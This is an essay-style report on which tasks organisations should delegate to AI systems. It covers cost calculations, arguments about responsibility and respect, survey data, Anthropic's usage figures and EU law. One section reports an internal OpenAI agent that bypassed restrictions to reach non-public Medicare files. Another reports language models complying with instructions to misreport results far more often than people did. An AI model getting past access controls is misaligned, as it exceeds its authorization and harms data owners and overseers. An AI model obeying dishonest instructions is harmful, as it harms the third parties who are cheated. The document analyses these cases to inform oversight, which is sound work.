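One alternative is to treat some features as vetoes, whatever the result of the calculation. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) does this for AI agents. It rules them out if nobody can verify the outcome or if the actions are irreversible or high-stakes, though a simpler AI system with less freedom to act may still be suitable. This keeps savings of time and money from outweighing a catastrophic risk. But applied literally, it would stop an agent from sending any letter, since a sent letter can't be recalled. It also seems to leave out the irreversible mistakes that people make. A veto makes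 more sense for harm that is both irreversible and severe, and even then the office should ask how often its caseworkers cause the same harm.

The office may not know the error rates either. If it examines 100 of the system's decisions and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be 3 per cent, because a system with that rate would get 100 decisions right about one time in twenty. If each error costs £10,000, a 3 per cent error rate costs an average of £300 a claim before any checking. Small trials are therefore least useful for measuring rare, expensive errors.

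The catch rate is harder still to measure, since nobody has a list of the errors that reviewers missed. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that include AI agents, recommends setting aside time for checking work and keeping records of error rates, review times and how often reviewers accept wrong work. The office could measure the last of these by slipping claims with known errors into the reviewers' queue and counting how many they catch.

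Finally, the rule counts the caseworker's £40 only as a cost, although deciding claims also keeps her in practice. When an error costs £500 and the checker catches 80 per cent, delegating saves £36 a claim. The office should leave the claim with her if the practice she gets from it is worth more than that. The value of this practice is hard to estimate, and is presumably higher for a trainee than for an experienced caseworker. Tomašev and colleagues allow for it in principle by including preserving human skill among the goals a delegator might have.

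### The objection that scoring gives false precision

One could object that this calculation gives false precision, because the office multiplies several guesses and gets £109, which looks like a measurement.

Averaging risk scores across tasks can hide the most dangerous ones. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) used a language model to sort conversations with an AI assistant into four tiers of criticality, from tier 0 for private, fully reversible tasks to tier 3 for tasks that are irreversible or have major public, financial or legal effects. The average tier was 1.37 for software development and 1.06 for academic coursework. These averages give a rough comparison between fields, but averaging treats the step from tier 0 to tier 1 as equal to the step from tier 2 to tier 3. An average of 1 could describe a field where every task is in tier 1, or one where two thirds of the tasks are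 in tier 0 and a third are in tier 3.

Scoring each feature out of five and adding up the scores would create the same problem, because a task's high scores for being short and cheap could outweigh its low score for being irreversible.

The expected-cost rule holds up better if the office uses it to find which assumption most affects the decision. In the £10,000 case with a catch rate of 80 per cent, doubling the cost of running the system adds £1 a claim. Raising its error rate from 5 to 6 per cent adds £20. Halving the catch rate adds £200 and reverses the decision. The office should therefore concentrate on measuring the catch rate, and it only needs to know whether that rate is above or below 54 per cent. It doesn't need this measurement in the £500 case.

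A manager who delegates the £10,000 claims because she trusts her reviewers still assumes that they catch enough errors. She hasn't put a number on the catch rate, so her colleagues can't see how high she assumes it is.

This reply has limits, because each threshold depends on other guesses. If the system gets 10 per cent of claims wrong instead of 5, the required catch rate rises from 54 to 77 per cent. A manager who has already decided to buy the software can also pick whatever numbers justify it. It seems sensible to apply the rule with both a low and a high estimate for each doubtful number, and to run a trial if the two give different answers.

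### Permission is separate from ability

The rule also assumes that the system is allowed to do everything it does to finish the task, but a system can do a task well and still exceed its authority. Suppose the office asks an agent to establish a man's income, and the agent finds a way into his bank's records and gets the figure right. The checker will find no error, but the office had no right to look at those records and so could not have given the agent that right.

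A similar incident happened in Australia in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal evaluation. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that when the agent could not get some of the information it requested, it bypassed the restrictions and reached non-public files behind a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI later apologised for the breach and its slow response. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the access broke any Australian law, and that the government plans to create a regulator.

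The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, according to Information Age, so the incident is a poor guide to how often a commercial product would do this. But it does show why an agent's ability is no substitute for authorization. A less capable agent might have given up at the restriction, whereas this one found a way past it. Making an agent better at its task can therefore reduce its errors but also increase the number of places it can get into without permission.

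Checking the finished work may not reveal the problem. Someone who read only the agent's findings on medical spending might have found nothing to object to. OpenAI identified the breach in August, nearly two months afterwards, during a review of past agent runs. An office needs a record of what an agent opened and changed, as well as a check on what it produced. Some benchmarks already test part of this. AppWorld, which *DelegateEval* describes, examines whether an agent made unintended changes as well as whether it completed its task.

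Tomašev and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires, such as permission to read certain rows of a database but not change them. If the agent passes part of the work to another agent, it should pass on only the access that part needs. They also want access to end automatically when monitoring software detects suspicious behaviour.

Such limits are useful only if the agent cannot get past them. The Medicare portal had security measures, and the agent got in anyway. The benefits office cannot rely on every other organisation's website to keep its agent out, so it should also restrict which outside systems the agent can contact. This restriction is just as necessary for an agent that almost never gets a claim wrong.

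## Are there tasks that no AI system should be given, however good it is?

Most of the reasons given so far for keeping a task with people would weaken if AI systems improved. A system that never misread a payslip or exceeded its permissions would give the benefits office much less to worry about. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that some tasks should stay with people anyway. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' remarks into questions, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it.

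Joseph Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) distinguishes what computers can do from what people should let them do. In a passage that *Judging Computation* quotes, he accepted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, but insisted that "they ought not be given such tasks".

It is less clear why Weizenbaum thought some tasks should not be given to computers. Just Tech's summary of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* describes his distinction between deciding, which a programmer can reduce to calculation, and choosing, which takes judgement and draws on things like emotion. The summary also attributes to him the view that computers will always lack compassion and wisdom. That is a claim about ability, and it would be false if someone built a wise computer. But in his reply to a hostile review by the AI researcher John McCarthy, Weizenbaum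 (1976) objected to the reading that his main points included a limit on how powerfully computers could reason. He wrote that his main point was that no single way of seeing the world, whether it comes from computing, science or religion, is enough to understand it.

A reason to withhold a task from every AI system must apply even to a system that decides as well as the best person would. Responsibility, respect and the value of doing something oneself might each be such a reason.

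### Responsibility

Suppose a system wrongly refuses a man's rent claim and he loses his flat. The argument from responsibility runs as follows:

1. When a grave decision goes wrong, someone must be answerable for it, which means giving reasons, accepting blame and putting things right.
2. People are answerable only for what they could foresee and control.
3. Nobody can foresee or control what a system that learns from data will do in a particular case, and the system cannot take the blame itself.
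4. If such a system makes a grave decision, then, nobody is answerable for it, so people should not hand such decisions over.

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem the *responsibility gap*. He argued that it would be unfair to hold the makers and operators of learning machines responsible in the traditional way, because they cannot predict what the machines will do. He did not call for a ban, because he thought it unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines.

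An organisation can try to close the gap by having a person approve each decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan to do this for unemployment claims in Nevada and cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. An AI tool analyses the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee reviews the recommendation and signs the decision. If the referee disagrees, they have to revise the document, and the department investigates the discrepancy.

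Five minutes is hardly enough to read a transcript, let alone weigh it. Disagreeing takes more work than signing and starts an investigation. If the ruling turns out to be wrong, the referee can be blamed for having signed it, but the signature doesn't make anyone properly answerable. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A person with little real control over an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, but this protects the system and the organisation behind it at that person's expense.

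The main objection to the argument is that institutions already answer for decisions that no individual made. A patient may die after a dozen small failures by different staff, none of whom made a grave decision. The hospital can still explain what happened, apologise, pay compensation and change its procedures. Similarly, OpenAI apologised for the Medicare breach although an AI agent had carried it out.

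A defender of the argument could reply that an institution feels no remorse and may come to treat compensation as a running cost. That worry is fair, but a person can still answer for the choice to use the system, because people can be responsible for a risk without foreseeing the particular harm. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose near a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even if she could not have predicted which one. Similarly, a director who uses a system to decide rent claims knows that it will wrongly refuse some of them. She can answer for how she tested it, how many errors she accepted and how quickly the office corrects them.

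This argument supports a condition on delegation rather than a ban. Before an organisation hands a grave decision to an AI system, someone with the power to change or stop the system should agree to take responsibility for the decision. If nobody will, the organisation should not delegate it.

### Delegation and dishonesty

People may also feel less responsible for what a machine does on their behalf. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game in which participants could earn more by lying. Participants watched ten rolls of a die and reported each result, earning one US cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which were worth 35 cents if reported honestly and 60 cents if all reported as sixes.

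The researchers assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program to do so in one of three ways.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 2, report 2" | about 75% |
| They chose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest examples to train the program | about 50% |
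| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

People who set the dial at random would have been "honest" about 14 per cent of the time, because only one of its seven positions counted as honest. The last figure therefore needs some care, but random choices do not explain it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial did so to the fullest extent, at least twice as many as chance would produce. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

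Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how uncomfortable it feels to ask for cheating. Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" has effectively told a lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. In a later experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI agent. The participants themselves classed about a quarter of the instructions as asking for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked for more of it from the AI. The vagueness of the instruction therefore seems to matter more than whether a machine receives it.

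The human and GPT-4 agents differed much more. When told to cheat fully, 42 per cent of human agents complied, compared with 93 per cent of GPT-4 agents. In a second game, agents declared someone's earnings for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross, and 26 per cent of human agents and 61 per cent of GPT-4 agents complied with such instructions. The human agents who refused gave up a bonus.

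In further tests of the die-roll game, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 79 per cent. The most effective safeguard was to end the user's instruction with an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls. General reminders about honesty worked well only on GPT-4. The stakes were a few cents, and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to what current systems would do.

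Still, the experiments point to a reason other than accuracy for keeping people in some tasks, which is that people may refuse an order. A caseworker whose manager tells her to reject every claim from one neighbourhood may say no. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) makes a related point about state power. He observes that relying on machine decisions makes a power easier to use, so requiring a person can restrain its use. His example is drones that could kill without a human operator. If keeping an operator led a state to use them less, without seriously harming its war effort, the state might be obliged to keep one.

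This reason seems to apply even to a system that reliably refuses wrongful orders, because whoever controls the system could probably change what it refuses, in every copy at once. A government that wanted a thousand human caseworkers to stop refusing would have to persuade, threaten or replace them.

### Respect

Someone who loses a home or goes to prison may want more than a correct decision. The argument from respect tries to explain why:

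1. Whoever judges a person in a serious matter owes that person respect.
2. Respect requires the judge to listen to the person's reasons, understand them and be willing to change the decision because of them.
3. An AI system can respond to reasons, but it does not understand them.
4. So only people should judge people in serious matters.

Many governments find the conclusion attractive. According to *The right to human decision*, bodies with authority over most of the world's population have endorsed some right to have a person review important automated decisions. Whether AI systems understand anything is disputed, but the argument has difficulties even if they understand nothing.

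Huq examined the possible moral grounds for a right to a human decision and concluded that none of them justifies it in general. He was writing about predictive software that governments use in areas such as welfare and bail. He first asked what counts as a human decision, since people design every such system and choose its data. He argued that the right is meaningful only if it requires a person's judgement after the system has classified someone.

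Huq then questions whether people feel more respected by a human judge. An official who handles dozens of cases a day may rank an applicant in minutes, discuss his failings in front of others, or simply dislike him, and some people would rather avoid that. Huq mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot that users found easier to talk to because they did not feel judged, which poses a problem for Weizenbaum's view of psychiatry. Huq also does not think a human judge is always easier to understand, because people often cannot explain how they reached a conclusion either.

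A harder case for Huq is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq accepts that this was troubling but doubts that a right to human review is the remedy. People whose claims the system correctly refused would appeal too, and some would succeed. Those with money, education or confidence would probably appeal more often than those with the strongest cases. He would rather test the system as a whole and correct its data, which could help everyone it had wrongly flagged.

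Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to arguments for using machines that rest on the flaws of human judgement. They say these arguments do not fully account for the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. This seems right as far as it goes, since a biased and tired judge can still know what it would be like to lose a child, which a machine may not. But it is hard to say how much inaccuracy we should accept for the sake of that understanding, because a wrong decision wrongs someone even when a sympathetic person makes it.

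Huq cites a study of domestic violence cases in which about 20 per cent of the defendants whom judges released offended again. Decisions based on a machine's forecasts could have cut that to 10 per cent. Keeping the decision with judges would therefore mean about 100 more repeat offenders for every 1,000 people released, and many of the victims would presumably be partners or former partners.

The true number of extra errors may be lower than 100. A method can reduce reoffending among those released simply by releasing fewer people, and jailing a defendant who would have done no harm is also an error. But if close to 100 extra errors remain after counting those defendants, respect for defendants is a weak reason to accept the errors, because the victims are owed respect too and had no say in the matter.

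The case is different when errors mainly harm the people who want a human judge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gets 20 rent claims in 1,000 wrong and caseworkers get 50 wrong. An applicant who wants a person to hear him could reasonably accept the higher risk for himself, whereas a defendant cannot accept a risk on behalf of his former partner. The office could therefore offer applicants the choice.

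One compromise is to let the system make the forecast and let a person hear objections to it. Huq points to studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk score made the predictions less accurate overall. Those studies are a good reason not to let officials override a system on a hunch, but a weaker reason to stop them correcting factual errors. Catherine Taylor needed somebody to notice that the record was wrong. An office could limit reviews to factual errors and count how many reviews improve the decision.

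### The value of doing it oneself

Some activities are worth doing partly because a particular person does them, and that part of their value is lost if an AI system does them instead, however good the result. A man who has an AI system remember his friend's birthday, choose the present and write the card has given her a present without thinking about her. A son or daughter who cares clumsily for a dying parent may still give something that a skilled machine could not. A painter may care about making the picture as well as having it.

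Self-government seems to be a similar case. If an AI system predicted how every citizen would vote and passed exactly the laws they would have chosen, citizens would no longer govern themselves, even though the laws would be the same. They would also miss out on the arguments in which people change their minds.

One objection is that this argument supports a person's choice to keep a task, but not a ban on handing it over. The painter has no reason to stop a shopkeeper from generating a picture for a leaflet. A daughter caring for a parent may have more energy for conversation if she hands over the lifting and washing. People disagree about which activities matter in this way, and a rule for everyone would impose one view of a good life.

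This objection succeeds for painting, but is weaker for things people do together. One citizen cannot maintain self-government if everybody else has handed it over to AI. A society may therefore need a common rule that elected people make the laws, whatever individual voters would prefer to delegate. Huq recognises a related benefit of human decisions, that they leave room to question and revise the law's aims. He adds that a political system can provide that room elsewhere, so the benefit does not require a person to decide every case. A separate argument is that people need to practise moral judgement to remain good at it.

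### Sentencing, organ allocation and a letter of condolence

Criminal sentencing is probably the best candidate for a task that should stay with people, but consistency is a strong argument for giving it to AI. Huq reports that differences between judges grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled, after the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005. According to one study he cites, a defendant who happened to get a harsh judge could receive a sentence six months longer.

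An AI system could easily sentence more consistently than a judge, but a consistent sentence may still be unjust. Forecasts of reoffending can eventually be checked against what happened, but there is no such check on how much punishment a burglar deserves. A community that sends someone to prison is also condemning what he did, and it seems reasonable that a member of that community should have to hear him, decide, and defend the sentence in public. Huq himself thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, although he treats this as a technical limit. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* notes how much AI has changed since he wrote. Current models can write a fluent argument about what a burglar deserves, but that does not give them the standing to condemn him. A court could still use a system to show the judge how far her planned sentence departs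 from sentences in similar cases.

The case for a human decision is much weaker in organ allocation, though the stakes seem just as grave. Transplant services already use formulas to rank patients. A patient waiting for a liver does not need a doctor to judge her character, and a fixed rule protects her from a doctor who prefers somebody else. Any extra errors that came from requiring a human decision could kill patients who did not choose that risk.

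People should still choose the formula's goal. The sickest patient may not be the one who would gain the most years from a new liver, and data can't settle which of them it is fairer to put first. In Weizenbaum's terms, a system can decide who comes first under a rule, but a public body should choose the rule and answer for it. If the service replaced the formula with a system that had learned its own priorities from past cases, it might be that nobody could say what the rule was, and the responsibility gap would return.

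A letter of condolence is nearly the opposite case. Hardly anything can go wrong, nobody is being judged, and an AI system may well write a better letter than a grieving friend. But the widow who reads it takes it as a sign that her friend spent time thinking about her husband. If a system wrote it from a one-line request, she is mistaken, even if every sentence in the letter is true. A law against such letters would be absurd. A friend who cannot find the words might ask a system for help, then add what she remembers about the husband and cross out what she does not mean.

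## What is being handed over now, and does it match what people want?

People already hand a good deal of work to AI systems. The most detailed figures come from the companies that sell these systems. The companies can see how their customers use AI, but they have an interest in the results, and outsiders can't read the conversations to check the figures.

### Delegation at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has begun measuring how much of its AI research and development is automated. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that the company adapted a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. At level AL3, AI and people collaborate, while at AL4, AI leads a task from start to finish under human supervision. The share of work that Claude led rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. AL3 and AL4 together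 made up more than 90 per cent, so most of the work was still collaborative.

Anthropic reported these figures about its own work, and a high number helps it promote its product. Its staff also know Claude unusually well. The 26 per cent is therefore a poor guide to what a hospital or a benefits office delegates.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the agents that employees were directing worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. This is also a company study, and hours are a loose measure. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from the same research that agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person's input. If the six hours include that waiting, the agents were active for little more than one hour.

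It is also unclear how closely anyone can supervise this much work. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Presumably most don't read it all, and the study describes employees building tools to monitor the agents instead. Setting up, directing and supervising AI accounted for 22 per cent of interactive AI sessions in spring 2026, up from 10 per cent the previous autumn, according to Business Today.

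### How Claude's users divide the work

Anthropic (2026) separates automation from augmentation in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. In automation, the user asks for a finished task and contributes little else, as in "translate this document". Asking for an edited email and then telling Claude to make it more casual also counts as automation. In augmentation, the user and Claude work on the task together. The trade news site PPC Land reports that augmentation made up 53 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai, the chat service, in February 2026, compared with 52 per cent in November 2025, so slightly under half were automation.

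This split counts a one-line translation the same as a whole website and leaves out companies that connect Claude directly to their own software. *Learning curves*, Anthropic's (2026) report on the February data, noted that coding was moving from collaborative chat to more automated use through these connections. Yet measured automation across all such connections fell sharply, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows are classified. The stable split on Claude.ai is therefore weak evidence that delegation has stopped growing.

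The June 2026 edition of the index has a more useful measure, rating how much Claude decides for itself from 1 to 5. Calculations and translations score low, while apps, games and presentations score high. A user can hand over a translation completely and still leave Claude little to decide, because the original text determines most of the answer.

Anthropic found that Claude had on average 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code, its product for running coding agents, than in chat and Cowork, a product for other work. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more of the work on the same tasks. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, but a single prompt in Claude Code.

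A gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model, so Claude Code users' choice of stronger models doesn't fully explain the difference. These users may already prefer to delegate. It also seems likely that a tool that starts work after one instruction leads people to hand over more authority than they would have chosen if asked.

### The first survey of what people would delegate

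Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, ran what they describe as the first empirical study of the factors behind people's preferences about delegating to AI. They chose 100 tasks, from diagnosing cancer to cleaning the house, and collected about 1,000 responses online. Half the respondents imagined doing the task themselves, and half imagined asking someone else to do it. Each rated one task on its difficulty, its risk and their trust in the AI. Those who imagined doing it themselves also rated their motivation. They then chose one of four arrangements:

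1. The person works alone.
2. The person leads and the AI assists.
3. The AI leads and the person assists.
4. The AI works alone.

Lubars and Tan asked people how much of various tasks they would hand to AI, on a four-level scale from no AI to full automation. The most popular choice was the second level, where the person leads and the AI assists, and no task had an average answer closest to full automation. Trust in the AI's ability correlated most strongly with wanting to delegate, at 0.52 for people's own tasks and 0.59 for tasks they would give to someone else. Risk and motivation had no significant correlation with delegation once Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests they ran.

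The result for risk is surprising because the harm a mistake could do is one of the main criteria for deciding whether a task is safe to hand over. Perhaps people mostly considered whether the AI would succeed and thought less about what would happen if it failed. But each task had only about five responses in each version of the survey. Motivation also seems to matter for at least some tasks. Respondents rated scheduling an important business meeting as riskier than reading a bedtime story to their child, yet they were much more willing to delegate the scheduling.

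### Workers, experts and investors

A much larger survey, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Between January and May 2025, the researchers asked 1,500 US workers about tasks from their own jobs and 52 AI experts about what AI systems could do. Both groups used a five-level scale of human involvement. The table adds invented examples from the benefits office.

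| Level | Human involvement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The AI handles the task alone | Sending appointment reminders |
| H2 | The AI needs minimal human input to do its best work | Sorting the post, with a clerk for illegible letters |
| H3 | The person and the AI are equal partners and do better than either alone | Writing a report for an appeal |
| H4 | The AI needs human input to succeed | Establishing whether two people live as a couple |
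| H5 | The AI cannot function without continuous human involvement | Talking to a family that faces eviction |

The workers also rated how much they would want an AI to do each task for them if it could do it completely. Their average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1 per cent of tasks, but it reached "a lot" for only about 7 per cent. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, workers were positive about only 17.1 per cent of tasks.

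Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts for 47.5 per cent of tasks and the same level for 26.9 per cent. Shao and colleagues take this to mean that workers want a bigger role than the technology requires. But they asked how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who chose a high level, such as H4, may have expected the AI to fail without particularly wanting to stay involved. The gap is therefore partly a disagreement about what AI can do, which a trial could settle. The experts' answers are also out of date, because agents have improved a lot since early 2025.

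To see where investment was going, Shao and colleagues used a language model to match companies backed by the startup investor Y Combinator with the tasks they might automate. Of these matches, 41.0 per cent involved tasks that workers had little desire to automate. They call this a critical mismatch, but there were about as many companies per task whether or not workers wanted the task automated. Investors seem more likely to have paid little attention to workers' wishes than to have gone against them.

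Actual use did not closely match those wishes either. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 per cent of Claude.ai use around the start of 2025, although some may employ few people.

### Preferences in everyday life

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) extended the question beyond paid work in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. They surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before, using a set of 45 tasks for AI agents, five in each of nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area by how much of it they would want an AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it).

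| Area | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 |
| Household management | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work and professional support | 1.96 |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

Apart from mental health, the areas differed less than one might expect, and opinions varied widely within areas. Even for mental health, 10 per cent of answers were for the AI to do everything and 32 per cent were for it to do nothing.

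Trust was again the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, went with 0.47 points more automation after allowing for the other factors. People also wanted more automation if they had already used AI for the task, expected to save money or wanted the AI to take the lead, though wanting the AI to take the lead is nearly the same as wanting more automation. They wanted less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no independent difference, even though it was high for finance and mental health.

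Respondents who wanted any AI involvement then described how it should work. They asked for help or collaboration in about two thirds of their answers, for the AI to do the task itself in nearly half, and for both in a quarter. One person wanted an agent to find suitable appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this preference *bounded autonomy*, meaning that the AI does much of the work while a person makes the final decision.

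The evidence for that preference is weaker than the name suggests. Respondents explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override what the AI did in only 8.8 per cent of their answers. Some may have taken that right for granted, but others may not have wanted it. The respondents were also judging hypothetical agents, and most already had a positive attitude to AI.

### What preferences can settle

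Surveys of this kind are good evidence of what people consent to and what they value in an activity. For example, only a caseworker herself knows whether she enjoys interviewing applicants or hates copying figures from payslips. In Shao and colleagues' survey, workers were less willing to automate tasks they enjoyed.

Preferences are much weaker evidence of whether a system would do the task well. Trust was the strongest predictor of preferences in both surveys that measured it, and trust can be misplaced. Lubars and Tan acknowledge that they did not consider how well people or machines performed. Suppose caseworkers want to keep calculating income because they think the system gets 15 per cent of cases wrong, when it gets 2 per cent wrong and they get 4 per cent wrong themselves. The office should show them the results and ask again. If they want to keep the interviews because they like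 meeting applicants, showing them error rates will not change their preference.

An office therefore needs to ask people for their reasons as well as their preferences. In Shao and colleagues' survey, 28 per cent of workers expressed worries or negative feelings about using AI. Of these, 45 per cent doubted its accuracy or reliability, 23 per cent feared for their jobs, and 16 per cent thought it lacked human qualities. A trial can address doubts about accuracy and reliability, but it can't show whether workers will keep their jobs.

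Surveys of workers also leave out the preferences of patients and customers, who bear many of the risks. A caseworker may gladly hand over a tedious check even though an applicant would lose their home if it went wrong. She may also keep a task that a system would do better for the applicant.

In one version of Lubars and Tan's survey, people imagined asking someone else to do the task, which is closer to the patient's position. These respondents were less willing to let AI explain a cancer diagnosis and the treatment options (1.4, where 1 means the person works alone) than to let it make the diagnosis (2.0). Five answers are too few to establish what patients want, but a hospital could not find out by consulting only its doctors.

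Averages can also hide disagreement. When Lubars and Tan's respondents imagined doing a task themselves, they agreed with each other hardly more than they would have by chance. Cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner were among the most divisive tasks.

### Who decides inside firms

Employees often decide whether to ask an AI system for a draft, but managers usually decide whether to reorganise a job around AI. Anthropic interviewed leaders, managers and staff at 58 of its US business customers. According to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*, the most valuable uses almost always required changes to processes, roles or reporting lines, which few employees can make alone. Five companies said they had pushed out staff who refused to adopt AI tools. Managers may also have limited freedom to choose if their competitors are automating.

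Employees have more influence when a firm depends on their expertise. One company in the study tried to double the output of its expert reviewers with an automated approval process. The reviewers resisted, and leadership considered offering them gift cards to comply. The episode suggests that imposing delegation can fail, but without a comparison to similar firms that consulted their staff, it doesn't show whether consulting the reviewers first would have changed the outcome. The interviews are also not a representative sample, and all the firms were paying customers of the company that interviewed them.

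Choosing to delegate may also feel different from having a manager impose it. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to records of how they used it. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and autonomy. But they had mostly chosen how to use Claude, and enthusiasm may have led them to delegate, so their answers are a poor guide to how a caseworker would feel if her manager moved her claims to an AI system.

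The office still has good reason to consult her before it decides, because she can explain, for example, that reading the payslips is how she notices that an applicant is ill. But she may not answer freely. Shao and colleagues warn that some workers may not have answered honestly, even to university researchers, because they worried about surveillance or their jobs. An employer that asks which parts of a job a machine could do should expect even more caution, unless it first says what will happen to the people who answer.

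## What does the law reserve for human decision?

The law may limit a manager's choice of tasks to hand over to an AI system, even after she has agreed on them with her staff. Some laws limit how much of a decision a system may make alone, or require that a person can step in. These are more common than laws that reserve a whole task for people, which are rare.

| Legal technique | Example | Status in late October 2026 |
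|---|---|---|
| A right not to be subject to solely automated decisions | Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation | In force since 2018, with amendments to the regulation under negotiation |
| A duty to make human oversight possible | Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | Passed in 2024, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| A ban on one type of fully automated decision | California's SB 947, on firing and discipline | Signed on 30 September 2026, applies from July 2027 |
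| Safeguards that increase with impact | Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | In force since 2019, revised since |
| An act reserved for people | US and Chinese statements on nuclear weapons | Political commitments from 2024, not binding |

### A right not to be subject to automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. Refusing a rent claim would have such an effect. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, the exceptions are decisions that the person has expressly consented to, that a contract makes necessary, or that EU or national law authorises. When an exception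 applies, the organisation must provide safeguards, such as a right to have a person intervene. The exception for decisions authorised by law matters most to public offices, because a government can pass a law allowing its system to decide claims alone.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an office can't escape the article by having a caseworker click "approve" on every refusal. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review must be more than a token gesture.

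*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice usually known as SCHUFA, dealt with another way of avoiding the article. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, whom the court calls OQ, and OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and argued that the lender had made the decision.

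Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that nobody disputed that refusing credit was serious enough for Article 22, or that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The dispute was over whether a score is itself a decision, and the court held that it is when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The law firm TLT points out that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", and that a ruling for SCHUFA would have left a gap in people's protection. The lender making the decision could hardly explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, would have had no duty to. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person never invokes it.

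It is still hard to tell when someone draws too strongly on a score. Suppose caseworkers refuse 98 of every 100 claims that a contractor's system scores as ineligible. They may be approving whatever the system recommends, or they may be reading every file and finding that the system is nearly always right. To show that its caseworkers really decide, an office needs other evidence, such as how long they spend on each file and whether they catch deliberately planted errors.

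The European Commission wants to loosen Article 22 of the GDPR. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the proposal moves away from a general ban and makes automated decisions easier. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, seems to have resisted. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), found that an early Council text appeared to drop the change. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). A summary of that position, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (Society for Computers & Law), lists several changes to the GDPR but none to Article 22. The law is not final, because talks with the European Parliament start only once its members have agreed their own position (The Brussels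 Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

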